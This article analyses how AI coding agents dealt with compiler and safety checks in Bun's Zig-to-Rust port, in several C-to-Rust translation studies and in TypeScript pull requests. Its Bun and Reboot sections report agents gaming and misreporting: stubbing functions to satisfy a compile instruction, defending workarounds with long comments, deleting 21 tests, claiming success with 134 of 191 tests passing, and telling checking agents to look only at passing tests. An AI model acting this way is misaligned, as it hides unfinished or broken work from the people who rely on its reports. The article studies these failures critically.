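| Unsafe cast that extends a lifetime | Never. Fix the ownership |
| `clone` on a byte slice or vector to escape a borrow | Never. Restructure, or change the field's type |
| `expect`, which panics on an error | Use it where the Zig declared an error impossible |
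| `todo!()` or another stub | Never. Translate the real body |

The second rule is "Do NOT reach for raw pointers just to silence borrowck" (the borrow checker). It was already in *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026), a copy of the guide from 6 May, the day the agents worked through the 16,000 errors. The recommended fix is similar to looping over positions in the inventory example, and it keeps the compiler's check.

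An agent could apply the permission in the first row to almost every pointer in Bun, because Zig has no keyword that separates safe code from unsafe code, and any Zig pointer can outlive its data.

The guide also restricted the use of lifetime parameters, the usual Rust solution for a struct that borrows data. A lifetime parameter, written `<'a>`, lets the borrow checker confirm that the data outlives the struct. For fields holding slices, agents had to choose between owned data, data that lasts for the whole program and a raw pointer, and they could not add a lifetime parameter in the first phase. For pointer fields, they had to copy the type listed in the guide's table exactly. The table allowed lifetime parameters in some cases but prescribed raw pointers in others, such as a pointer from an object back to its parent.

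Under the guide's rules, every file was supposed to end with a short status note, but two days after the merge michaellady found one in only one of 1,448 files. No automatic check enforced this, though a later clean-up may also have removed the notes.

### Stubs and long comments

Sumner told the agents fixing compiler errors to get all the crates to compile. They began replacing functions that had errors with stubs and writing suspiciously long comments to defend their workarounds.

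The stubs were plainly shortcuts, because they left features out when the original Zig functions were there to translate. They satisfied the literal instruction, which mentioned only compiling, but not the guide's stated aim of capturing the logic of each Zig file faithfully.

Sumner changed the process instead of correcting the stubs by hand. He added a rule that the reviewing agents must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, since in that case "the code is wrong — fix the code". Sumner says the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

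The merged code supports this, as michaellady found only one live `todo!()` or `unimplemented!()` in it. The recovered guide may show another part of the remedy. Its ban on stubs also rules out "blocked_on" deferrals, probably because agents had been marking unfinished code with that label, as michaellady describes. The ban also covers `#[cfg(any())]`, which excludes the code after it from compilation. In one later phase, an agent automatically failed the review if it switched a module back off.

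These rules catch explicit stubs, but a placeholder in Bun's module resolver got through. The resolver stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version gave each block room for 2,048. The port used 64, with a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real one. The placeholder compiled, passed the whole test suite and stayed in the code. It cut the maximum from 8.4 million file names to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some users' projects that exceeded the new limit. michaellady counted another 3,376 comments in the merged code marking work still to do for the port.

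### Counting the unsafe code

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. AI models produced the audit, which was meant to guide a clean-up before the first release. By their estimate, about 9,300 blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, many of them where Bun calls C or C++ libraries.

A site counted as "removable" only if, after the change, safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour there in a release build, so moving the unsafe code into a wrapper did not qualify. Two models classified sites independently, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by checking the code. The models classified individual sites only for the four largest of 15 patterns and estimated the rest, so the figure of 9,300 is approximate.

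In *AI and Rust triggers* on a FreeBSD forum, cracauer@ also counted the lines containing `unsafe {` at the time of the merge, and Sumner gave rounded counts in July.

| Date and source | Unsafe count | Lines of Rust | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May, cracauer@ | 10,428 | 732,281 | 14.2 |
| 21 May, Bun's audit | 13,365 | about the same | about 18 |
| 8 July, Sumner | about 13,000 | about 780,000 | 16.7 |

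The first two rows may differ largely because the audit counted every `unsafe`, not only those that open a block. The total barely fell in the seven weeks between the audit and July, so even if the team removed some, it had hardly begun to work through the 9,300.

In July the unsafe blocks covered about 27,000 lines, or 3.5 per cent of the code, which Sumner rounds up to 4. Sumner says 78 per cent of the blocks are a single line, such as one call into a C library, so the others must average about six lines. Short blocks are easier to read, but they can still depend on distant code. The raw-pointer repair in the inventory example also had a one-line unsafe block, and an edit to a different method made it read freed memory.

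A popular comparison set Bun's 13,000 unsafe blocks against 73 in uv, a Python package manager also written in Rust. Size does not explain the gap, because at Bun's density a program with 73 blocks would have about 4,400 lines, and uv is far longer. But the comparison is weak evidence of how agents write Rust, because uv does not contain a JavaScript engine written in C++ and was not translated from Zig. Even if the team removed all 9,300 blocks, the remaining 4,000 would come to about five per 1,000 lines. The comparison also changed as it spread, and the article *Bun 1.4* presents 73 as the average for hand-written Rust projects of similar size.

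Other JavaScript runtimes would be a better comparison, but their counts also depend on which code each repository contains. Bun's audit explains that unsafe code is densest in packages that only connect Rust to a C++ engine and sparsest in runtimes whose engine is written in Rust. Bun keeps the connecting code in the same repository as the rest of its code. Deno, a rival runtime, keeps it in a separate package and has much of its runtime in TypeScript, so a count of Deno's main repository omits much of the unsafe code that Deno relies on.

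### The PathString bug

Within two days of the merge, a bug report on GitHub showed that safe code could cause undefined behaviour in the port. The fault was in `PathString`, a type that stores a file path. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the report, which looks like this in simplified form:

```rust
pub struct PathString {
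    ptr: *const u8,
    len: usize,
}

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(path: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: path.as_ptr(), len: path.len() }
    }

    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}

let name: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(&b"config.json"[..]);
let path = PathString::init(&name);
drop(name);
println!("{:?}", path.slice()); // reads released memory
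```

`init` borrows the bytes of the path but keeps only their address and length, so the compiler considers the borrow over when `init` returns. The program can then drop `name` while `path` still holds the address. `slice` turns the address back into a reference. Its signature ties that reference to the `PathString` rather than to the bytes, so the compiler accepts the reference even after the bytes are freed. The last line reads freed memory even though the caller wrote no unsafe code, so the type is unsound.

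The build passed because the compiler does not check whether an address in an unsafe block is still valid. Bun's tests were unlikely to find the fault because they are written in TypeScript and can reach `PathString` only through Bun's own callers. The fault does not appear as long as those callers keep the path alive. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) relays developers' remarks that it appears only in particular patterns of use. Miri, which interprets Rust programs and reports undefined behaviour on the execution paths it follows, needs a test that drops the bytes before reading the `PathString`. Miri cannot show that code is sound, according to Rust's description of the tool.

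The proposed fix marked `init` as unsafe. Callers would then need an unsafe block, in which they take responsibility for keeping the bytes alive. This makes the interface honest, but the program does the same as before, and the unsafe count goes up. A lifetime parameter is the stronger repair:

```rust
pub struct PathString<'a> {
    bytes: &'a [u8],
}
```

With `init` and `slice` adapted to match, the compiler rejects `drop(name)` with error E0505, because `path` still borrows the bytes. The guide told agents to leave this kind of parameter out of structs that hold slices. If they followed it here, they had few good options, because owning the bytes would have meant copying each path, and the borrowed bytes don't last for the whole program.

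The team later made this stronger repair to a similar type, `StringJoiner`, which assembles a string from pieces. It too stored bare addresses, so every caller had to know that the pieces had to stay in memory until they were joined. On 28 May, Sumner (2026, *strings*) tied the borrowed pieces to a real lifetime, which exposed a read of freed memory.

For the same reason, Bun's audit lists fixing soundness and reducing the unsafe count as separate tasks. The first of its eight steps is to correct safe functions that are wrong, which does not reduce the count.

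### Faults that the translation added

The translation to Rust created undefined behaviour that the Zig version did not have, but many of the port's raw pointers were just as dangerous in Zig, where they had no label. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion among programmers, one commenter argued that `unsafe` in the port is "merely documenting pre-existing behavior in the original", which describes those pointers well.

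Rust requires a mutable reference to have exclusive access to its data while it is in use, and the compiler optimises on that basis. Zig pointers don't have this restriction. Many of Bun's methods run JavaScript, which can call back into the same object through a different pointer. When agents translated the Zig pointer in such a method as `&mut self`, these callbacks violated Rust's exclusive-access rule.

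Before the merge, agents searched the port for such cases. They began with 277 candidates, kept 73 after review and confirmed from the machine code of an optimised build that 23 of them really did go wrong. One was a function that waits for a condition, here in simplified form:

```rust
fn wait_for(&mut self, done: &mut bool) {
    while !*done {
        self.tick();
    }
}
```

`tick` runs pending work, which can set the flag through another pointer. But `done` is an exclusive reference to that flag, so the compiler assumed that `tick` could not change it. The compiled program read the flag once and, if it was false, looped forever.

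Another 46 places broke the same rule but happened to work in that build, and the last four were in Windows code that the agents could not check. For methods that JavaScript can call, the team generally fixed the problem by using a shared reference and holding the fields that change in types such as `Cell`. Shared mutability is the right design here, because these objects change by several routes. michaellady checked the merged code and found that one of the 23 faults, in the handling of encrypted connections, was still there. *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly digest, reports that the team also began running Miri on selected crates soon after the merge, and that the same work fixed a serious fault in how one collection type shared its data.

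### Regressions, fixes and release

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved assertions, which check that a condition holds. Bun's Zig code evaluated the condition in all builds, whereas Rust omits `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from release builds. In Bun's development server, the condition in one assertion also added a file to the list used for live reloading. Debug builds worked, but release builds skipped this step, and live reloading sometimes broke. The regression came from following the guide, which told agents to translate `assert` as `debug_assert!`.

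Against these, Sumner counts 128 bugs that affect the last Zig version but not the Rust one. The largest improvement he reports is in memory use. After 2,000 builds of one project in a single process, the old version used 6,745 megabytes and the new one used 609. An earlier attempt to fix this memory leak in Zig never reached users because, without `Drop`, the team was not confident enough to merge it.

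The difference between 128 and 19 doesn't measure the benefit of Rust. The 128 range from crashes to miscoloured help text, and they include work done after the merge with better leak detection. The 19 are only the regressions known before the first stable release. A security review shortly after the merge also led to fixes for 36 reachable faults, though michaellady doesn't say how many of them the Zig version shared. The team rejected three further automatic fixes from that review, one of which would have introduced a use-after-free.

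The Rust version has worked well in production so far. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed the switch in July by finding 563 Rust file names inside the Claude Code program. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, had problems with a memory leak and with a pool of database connections that stopped working after a pause. The Rust version handled both, and Prisma put it into production before the stable release.

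That release came on 20 August. The official *Bun 1.4* announcement (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) listed the rewrite last in a long summary of new features, and Willison remarked on how little emphasis it received there. Version 1.4.1 has since followed.

### Shortcut or instruction?

Critics took the 13,000 unsafe blocks as a sign that Claude had written C++ in Rust syntax. The main reply is that a person asked for a faithful translation of code that was already unsafe. A programmer named Forrest, in a video condensed by YouTube Summaries, attributed about 2,400 blocks to unavoidable calls into C and C++ and another 8,000 or so to the Zig original.

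The documents support the general point. Sumner chose a line-by-line port and put off reducing the unsafe code. The guide permitted unsafe code wherever the Zig was unsafe, and the table of fields required many of the raw pointers. Agents also wrote their first drafts without running the compiler, so the unsafe blocks in those drafts cannot have been reactions to compiler errors.

Forrest's figure of 8,000 is probably too high, though. In Bun's audit, three causes (performance, the Zig port and calls into other languages) account for two-thirds of the 13,365 sites, or about 8,900. If 2,400 of those are calls into C and C++, performance and the Zig port account for at most 6,500 combined. Some of the remaining third, such as code for callbacks, also had a counterpart in Zig, but the audit doesn't trace all of it to the original.

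Most of the 9,300 removable unsafe blocks are better described as technical debt that Sumner knowingly accepted in return for speed and familiar code than as shortcuts by the agents. Many of them could be made safe only by changing the code's structure, and the guide told agents to keep the structure of the Zig code. The stubs and the defended workarounds are the clearest shortcuts by the agents themselves.

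There may be others among the unsafe blocks that agents added on 6 May while fixing compiler errors. A rule barred the agents from using raw pointers to fix those errors. The main branch shows the whole port as a single change, but the working branch recorded that phase in 1,610 commits. Comparing the unsafe code added in those commits with the corresponding Zig would show how often the agents broke the rule.

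## Translating C into safe Rust: what happens when unsafe code is counted

The Bun port left about 13,000 unsafe blocks to deal with later. Several groups that translated C into Rust in 2026 instead measured unsafe code as part of the result, and one banned it. C is hard to translate for the same reason as Zig. A C program can keep any number of pointers to the same data and write through all of them, so the C equivalent of the `scores` example compiles. Safe Rust forbids that kind of sharing, so a translator must either reorganise the data or keep the pointers in unsafe code.

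Turning every C pointer into a raw Rust pointer works very well if passing tests is all that matters. A tool called c2rust does this mechanically, without a language model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, ran it on C solutions to 104 contest problems from the programming site LeetCode. Of the translations, 100 compiled, and all of those passed every test. But 97.94 per cent of the lines were inside unsafe blocks, so the Rust code could corrupt memory in nearly all the ways the C code could.

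A safe translation also needs information that C code leaves out. Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, gives examples such as whether a pointer may be null, how long its buffer is, and when the program should free it. C usually passes a buffer's address and length as separate values, with nothing linking them. A Rust slice holds both, so the translator has to trace the length back through the callers before changing the types. That is much more work than wrapping the failing line in an unsafe block.

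### Where the unsafe code comes from

Liu and colleagues write that models frequently resort to unsafe blocks or raw pointers when the borrow checker rejects their code, but they don't measure how often this happens. The study they cite for the claim is about unsafe code in existing Rust projects. They give a plausible example, a loop that stores references to strings which Rust frees at the end of each pass. They say models wrap such code in unsafe blocks or leak the memory on purpose, when the fix is to store the strings themselves.

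Liu and colleagues credit the repair advice in AdaTrans, their system for feeding compiler errors back to the model, for the near absence of unsafe code in its translations. Their measurements give this claim little support, because the model produced hardly any unsafe code without the advice. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. When it translated each program in one go, without compiler feedback, 1.05 per cent of the files contained unsafe code. With AdaTrans, the figure was 1.19 per cent, or one solved program in each of three runs. A better test would compare AdaTrans with a loop that passes on compiler errors without the advice. Liu and colleagues built such a loop but left it out of their safety comparison.

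The repair loop made the translations more correct. AdaTrans uses the compiler's error code to look up advice and adjusts the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is. The temperature is low for syntax errors, medium for ownership errors and high for programs that compile but give wrong answers. If the same kind of error comes up more than three times in a row, AdaTrans discards the draft and starts again from the C source. AdaTrans solved 81 per cent of the problems, whereas 20 independent attempts by the plain model solved 61 per cent. The loop without advice, which stopped as soon as the code compiled, got 97 per cent of the programs to compile but only 47 per cent to give the right answers, although the missing advice accounts for part of that gap.

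The unsafe code that Liu and colleagues describe seems to come more from copying the C code than from trying to get past the compiler's checks. In the problem that repeatedly led to unsafe code, the C solution stored lookup tables in global variables, and the model copied them as `static mut`, Rust's unsafe kind of global variable. Another translation also did this in its first draft, before the compiler had rejected anything. After 13 repair steps, including two fresh starts, it had no unsafe code left.

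Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, tested imitation more directly by hiding the C source from the model. They had GPT-5.2 write plain-language specifications of 300 short C programs, covering inputs, outputs, guarantees and error handling but not code structure. To check each specification, they had the model write a new C program from it and ran the tests. If the tests failed, they corrected the specification, up to three times. GPT-5.2 then translated each program into Rust from the C source, the specification or both.

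| Input to the model | Programs passing, of 300 | Unsafe blocks | Unsafe lines | Type casts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C source only | 296 | 82 | 342 | 1,756 |
| C source and specification | 295 | 22 | 48 | 884 |
| Specification only | 286 | 14 | 14 | 691 |

The last three columns cover the 285 programs that passed in all three settings. Translations from the specification alone had about a sixth as many unsafe blocks as those from the C code alone, and 96 per cent fewer unsafe lines. But most of that drop came from adding the specification while the model could still see the C code. Hiding the C code as well reduced the number of blocks only from 22 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. So providing a specification seems to matter more than hiding the C code.

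Tadesse and colleagues also compared the programs by hand. When the model had only the C source, it kept C's loop structure in 91 per cent of translations and its fixed-size arrays in 70 per cent. It replaced the algorithm with a cleaner equivalent in 1.7 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent when it had only the specification. The type casts are mostly another sign that the model was imitating C. A cast from one number type to another is legal in safe Rust and cannot corrupt memory by itself, though it can silently turn −1 into a very large positive number.

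Without the checking step, only 259 of the specification-only translations passed, because the specifications left out details such as the starting value of a calculation. The checked pipeline cost about $17 for the whole set, four times as much as translating from source alone. Its pass rate may be inflated, since the same tests were used both to correct the specifications and to score the translations. The programs average about 65 lines of C, and the specifications don't cover ownership or shared state, which cause most of the trouble in larger programs.

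### Five measures of unsafety

Bun's headline figure counts unsafe blocks, which is easy to lower without making the code safer. Merging ten small unsafe blocks into one large block lowers the count by nine, but the compiler checks no more of the code than before and may check less. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used five other measures, taken from an earlier translation project.

They started with c2rust's output for seven Unix utilities and eight libraries, and used GPT-4o to make it safer one function at a time. For each function, the model writes a safe version and a wrapper with the old raw-pointer interface, so existing callers still work. If the pair still fails to compile or breaks a test after five attempts, the system restores the old function. A mechanical pass then removes most of the wrappers and converts the arguments at each call instead. Finally, an agent that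 can search and edit the whole program works on what is left, such as global variables used in many files.

This table shows the results for `cat`, a utility that prints files, and for all seven utilities together.

| Measure | What it counts | `cat`, before and after | Change over seven utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer declarations | Places where the code gives something a raw pointer type | 192 → 95 | −47% |
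| Pointer dereferences | Uses of a raw pointer to reach data | 317 → 170 | −57% |
| Unsafe lines | Lines inside unsafe blocks | 5,625 → 3,407 | −49% |
| Unsafe casts | Conversions that bypass Rust's type rules | 3,116 → 1,463 | −62% |
| Unsafe calls | Function calls inside unsafe blocks | 1,038 → 1,076 | −10% |

In `cat`, four measures fell by 39 to 53 per cent while unsafe calls rose. The function `gettext_quote` shows how this can happen. It used to take a raw pointer to some text and now takes a safe reference, which removes the pointer dereferences from its body. Its callers still hold raw pointers, though, so each call to it still involves an unsafe call, now to the conversion function `CStr::from_ptr`. A function with two text arguments needs two conversions per call, so the number of unsafe calls can rise.

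For a reviewer, the change is still an improvement. The function's own logic is now in code that the compiler checks, and the remaining unsafe code consists of short conversions that all depend on the pointer leading to valid text. But judging by the fall in dereferences alone would overstate the gain.

A low count also means little if the program doesn't work. EvoC2Rust, a rival system in the comparison, produced fewer pointer declarations and unsafe calls than ENCRUST on the seven utilities, but none of its translations compiled. ENCRUST's translations passed all their tests, although those tests run only 314 of the utilities' 1,210 functions. Sim and colleagues identify one edit that can get past both the compiler and the tests. If other code has stored a function's address as an untyped pointer, changing the function's argument types causes no compiler error, and the program goes wrong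 only when it calls the function through that address. Their system searches for such cases before it removes a wrapper.

### Rules for function interfaces

Sartakov's method also begins with c2rust and replaces one function at a time, but it judges the result by the form of the code. The program translated was iodine, about 12,500 lines of C that carry internet traffic inside DNS queries, the messages computers use to look up website addresses. Translation starts with functions that call no others in the program and moves up to their callers, so each function is translated after the ones it calls. An agent describes what the function does, rewrites it and compiles the program. The program must then carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds. If it fails, the system runs the old and new versions on the same input and shows the agent where they diverge.

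The rewritten code has to meet five criteria, which the build enforces as errors:

1. No function has `unsafe` in its signature, though its body may contain small unsafe blocks.
2. Functions take buffers as slices instead of raw pointers.
3. Global variables use atomic types or a `Mutex`, never `static mut`.
4. Only functions that C code calls directly use C's calling convention.
5. Rust's standard library replaces C's string and memory functions, such as `strlen` and `free`.

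Sartakov deliberately leaves out the total number of unsafe blocks. c2rust marks whole functions as unsafe, and a good rewrite replaces that marking with narrow unsafe blocks around the few operations that need them. The number of blocks can therefore rise as the code improves.

That is a sound reason, but code can meet all five criteria and still be memory-unsafe. The first criterion ensures only that a function's interface looks safe, although Sartakov says it ensures that the function's safety conditions hold there. Bun's `PathString` has functions with safe signatures, takes the path as a slice, and uses no global variables or C functions. It meets all five criteria, yet safe code could make it read freed memory.

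The project removed 95 per cent of the markers of C-style interfaces but only 57 per cent of the raw pointer arithmetic and similar operations. The remaining 198 operations were in code that exchanges data with C and the operating system. The work took one developer 37 hours over four days. The agent rewrote the functions, while the developer chose what to do next and handled problems that crossed file boundaries. In one such problem, Rust treated six copies of the same C data type as different types.

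### Translating by feature under a ban on unsafe code

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) allowed no unsafe blocks. Their system, Reboot, used Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C.

Replacing one function at a time preserves much of the C design, because each new function has to fit the ones around it. Reboot divides the work by feature instead. Agents first strip features from the C program, one or a few at a time, checking that each smaller version still runs and passes the tests that still apply. They then translate the smallest version into Rust and add the features back in reverse order. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, stripping features produced 17 versions, the smallest of which could do little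 more than print text.

Each stage is a complete program, so the tests compare its behaviour and the agents can change its internal structure. They did so when they added regular expressions (search patterns for text) to mujs. The C code handles an error by jumping out of several nested functions, and it keeps pointers in a shared record so it can free the memory afterwards. The Rust version returns the error through each function in turn and frees the memory automatically. This required changing function signatures throughout the feature, which would have been difficult one function at a time.

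At every stage, one agent writes the code, a second runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, and a third rejects unsafe blocks and poor structure. A manager agent decides who works next. All six finished translations had no unsafe blocks and passed every test the agents had been given. The translations passed 62 to 92 per cent of the tests the agents never saw. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780.

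One of the researchers still had to step in 29 times across the six programs, for about five minutes each time, but did so only in writing and never edited the code. Ten of these interventions were about what the task required, including one where an agent reported success with 134 of 191 tests passing. Six others dealt with misbehaviour. For example, the testing agent for mujs deleted 21 tests on the assumption that the program did not yet support the features they covered.

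Late in the translation of picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, the reviewing agent found 83 unsafe blocks. The translating agent replied that it could not remove them all, because calls to the operating system require unsafe code. The researcher disagreed and told it to use existing libraries with safe interfaces. The agent then reported that it was done, but four unsafe blocks remained inside functions with safe signatures.

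Sartakov's first criterion would have allowed those four uses, as would ordinary Rust practice if the functions were sound, but the researcher did not allow them. One was `transmute`, which turned integers into values of a type with a fixed list of options. An integer outside the list would have caused undefined behaviour, so replacing `transmute` with explicit conversion code was a real repair. The others involved `fork`, which starts a copy of a running program, and `ftruncate`, which shortens a file. The researcher let the agent drop both features, so C programs that call them in the new picoc get an error message.

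A count of zero unsafe blocks covers only the project's own code. A library that provides a safe interface to the operating system contains unsafe code itself. Moving a project's unsafe calls into such a library is usually an improvement, because many projects use and test it, but the program still depends on unsafe code.

### What replaced the unsafe code

These projects don't report total clones, so it's unclear how much of the removed unsafe code was replaced with copying. Sartakov does give a total for wrappers in iodine, where 37 global variables moved from `static mut` into atomic types or a `Mutex`. Examples from the projects show the drawbacks of each substitute.

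ENCRUST relies heavily on copying. When it converts a C record into a safe Rust one, its rules require copying all the data that the record's pointers lead to. Taking ownership of the data would be more efficient, but Rust would then free memory that untranslated functions still use. Sim and colleagues did not measure the effect on speed. As in the inventory example, a change to the copy may never reach the original, and only the tests guard against that.

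Two clones in the Rust version of mujs were repairs rather than shortcuts, because they closed security holes in the C code. In one case, the C code kept a pointer to an object's property while it ran a user's function, which could delete that property. The Rust version keeps its own copy, which remains valid. In the other, the C code kept a pointer to text that the garbage collector (the part of an interpreter that frees unused memory) could release too early, and the Rust version copies the text.

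The mujs translation also replaced the garbage collector with `Rc` and `RefCell`, which removed a class of bugs in the old collector. But if two objects refer to each other, their reference counts never reach zero, and the program never frees them. Wang and colleagues call this a standard trade-off where leaks are acceptable. Leaks probably are acceptable for a short script, but a server that ran scripts for weeks could slowly run out of memory.

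The C code in iodine steps through a DNS message with a pointer to a pointer, while the Rust version keeps a position number and uses it to index a slice. If the position is past the end of the slice, the program panics instead of reading memory beyond the message.

Locks caused iodine's worst failure. The agent wrapped three global variables in `Mutex` types in one step. The program compiled and opened a connection, but then no data arrived. Two lock-ordering patterns had caused a deadlock, which left the program waiting forever, and the compiler doesn't detect deadlocks. Sartakov went back to wrapping one variable at a time, with a full run after each.

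Reboot's translations took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long as the C programs to run all their tests. For comparison, Wang and colleagues had the same agents translate each program in one piece, without the feature stages. The resulting version of awk, a text-processing language, passed all 279 of its tests but took about 71 times as long as the C version, and they do not trace the cause. A reviewer who looked only at the test results and the unsafe count would have accepted this version.

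### From "compiles" to "compiles without unsafe"

The projects used different models and programs, so their totals don't show which target works best. The picoc case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because the program and the tests stayed the same. The agent had left 83 unsafe blocks and said it could not remove them all. After one firm instruction, four were left, and after a second, there were none. So the agent had chosen to leave most of the 83, and it removed them once the checks and a person rejected them.

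The stricter target also made the code safer. Wang and colleagues put 20 old security flaws back into mujs and translated it again. In the Rust version, 14 were gone and four had turned into crashes or similar failures without memory corruption. The last two, which let an attacker exhaust the program's memory for nested calls, remained because safe Rust does not prevent them. The model may have seen the published fixes during training, so Rust's rules may not account for all of the improvement.

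A ban on unsafe code blocks only one of the four ways past a compiler error. Agents can still copy data, move checks to run time or leave out features, and all three happened in these translations. The results on unseen tests show that much of the behaviour could still be wrong. Nobody ran the same agents with unsafe code allowed, so the results don't show that the ban was the cause.

Agents can also break the rules when a task is hard enough. When Reboot's agents had to translate pocketpy, the largest of the six interpreters, in one piece, the translating agent first wrote a Rust program that ran the original C program. Running another program requires no unsafe block in Rust. The system caught this, and the manager agent later gave up on the task. On a second attempt, in which the manager could not give up, it told the checking agents to look only at the tests that already passed.

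## The any type in agents' TypeScript pull requests

Most coding agents work on smaller jobs than the Bun port or the C translations, such as fixing a bug in an existing project. They submit much of this work as pull requests on GitHub, where researchers can compare it with people's. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) found that agents' TypeScript pull requests added the type `any` nine times as often as people's did. This difference is weaker evidence of shortcuts than its size suggests.

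### Three edits that hide one error

This program looks up an email address that isn't there:

```ts
const emails = new Map([["ada", "ada@example.org"]]);
const found = emails.get("bob");
console.log((found as any).toUpperCase());
console.log((found as string).toUpperCase());
console.log(found!.toUpperCase());
```

The map has no entry for Bob, so `found` is `undefined`, JavaScript's value for something missing. With strict checking on, the compiler rejects a plain `found.toUpperCase()` because `found` may be undefined. The last three lines suppress that error with `any`, a type assertion and a non-null assertion, in that order. All three compile, but each throws a `TypeError` if it runs.

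`any` turns off the most type checking. After either assertion, the compiler still treats the value as a string and would catch a misspelt method name. With `any` it would not, and the method's return value is also `any`, so later code that uses it isn't checked either.

A proper fix must specify what the program should do when there is no address. Writing `found?.toUpperCase()`, which calls the method only if there is a value, satisfies the compiler without an escape hatch. But in this example the program prints "undefined" and continues, which could be worse than an error if nobody notices.

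### How Lee and colleagues counted

The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset covering five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Lee and colleagues started with 33,596 requests by agents and 5,080 by people. A script kept those that edited a TypeScript file and either changed type-related code or had words such as "type", "generic" or "any" in the title or description. That left 1,083 requests by agents and 655 by people. One GPT-4o agent then judged whether each request was about types, and a second checked the verdict. The final sample had 545 requests by agents and 269 by people.

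On 50 pull requests that two researchers had labelled by hand, the script found 85 per cent of the type-related ones but was right only 74 per cent of the time overall. The GPT-4o stage then made no mistakes, though 50 pull requests is a small test.

Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The totals across the sample were about 1,180 and 65. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex added 2.34. Devin and Claude Code also added more than they removed, but Copilot removed more.

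Agents also used more of TypeScript's advanced type features. Claude Code used 6.74 different features per pull request and the other four agents used between 5.50 and 5.96, compared with 2.66 for people. Agents used all of these features more than people did, both the ones that make type checking stricter and the ones that bypass it, such as type assertions and non-null assertions.

Lee and colleagues write that agents are nine times "more likely" to introduce `any`, but nine is the ratio of two average counts. They don't report the share of pull requests that added at least one. Their effect size is 0.32, which is small by convention. It is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary. This implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average, so the counts must be very uneven. For example, the average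 and standard deviation would be similar to these if nine in ten agent pull requests added no `any` and the tenth added about 22.

A few huge pull requests can't account for the whole difference, because the significance test compared ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. But a minority of pull requests may still account for most of it.

### Size, source and missing diffs

Lee and colleagues did not adjust the counts for the size of the change, and a longer change has more room for every construct. It isn't clear whether an adjustment would raise or lower the agents' counts relative to people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives median sizes for requests of all kinds in AIDev, with 52 changed lines for people, 61 to 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for Claude Code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) looked only at merged requests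 and found that people's were larger. Neither comparison covers the 814 requests in the type study.

A rate per hundred type annotations would be more informative. The feature counts suggest that agents write more type code of every kind, which alone would raise their count of `any`.

A count of `any` based on a diff's added lines can also include uses that were already there. When somebody edits a line but leaves its `any` in place, the diff shows the old line as removed and the new one as added.

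The agent and human pull requests also came from different sets of repositories. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, the human requests came from repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and the agent requests from repositories with more than 100. When Kraishan restricted the data to repositories that had both agent and human requests in the same period, only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent requests remained. Popular projects may be more likely to have lint rules against `any`, which would explain some of the difference between agents and people.

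The tasks probably differed too. Using `any` as a temporary placeholder may be reasonable when converting old JavaScript to TypeScript, but it is unnecessary when correcting a single type. Copilot's good result may only reflect requests to remove `any`, since the GPT-4o filter's examples of type-related requests included converting `any` to specific types.

A more basic problem is that the source of the human diffs is unclear. AIDev has file-level diffs for agents, but Ogenrwot and Businge found no commit data for the human pull requests and had to fetch it from GitHub. Lee and colleagues describe analysing diffs but don't say whether they fetched any for the human pull requests. If some were missing, the human count would be too low. Their code and filtered data are public, so somebody could check this.

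### Why an `any` need not be a shortcut

Some uses of `any` are ordinary TypeScript. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) reports on an AI agent's search of the 100 most-starred TypeScript repositories on GitHub for types built from a function's parameters or result. Almost every definition of such a type had a constraint like `(...args: any[]) => any`, which means "any function" and contains two `any` types. The constraint is not fully safe, but experienced programmers routinely use it in well-known projects.

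Lee and colleagues hypothesized that agents would exploit the type system to get past checks instead of solving the problem, and they conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness and maintainability". Their data can't establish that, because they saw the submitted code but not the compiler's errors, the instructions or the drafts in between. An `any` might have been in the first draft, before the compiler had reported anything, like the unsafe code in Bun's first drafts. The user might also have asked for a quick prototype, and Lee and colleagues note that the effect of users' requirements was outside their scope.

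Missing information is another possible cause. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compared tools that use language models to add types to Python code. The researchers sampled 100 cases that one tool got right and another got wrong. Of these, 54 involved complex types, which often needed evidence from outside the function. In an example from the web framework FastAPI, the unsuccessful tool never retrieved the function whose return type gave the answer, and chose a vaguer type. A coding agent that lacked such information could easily use `any`.

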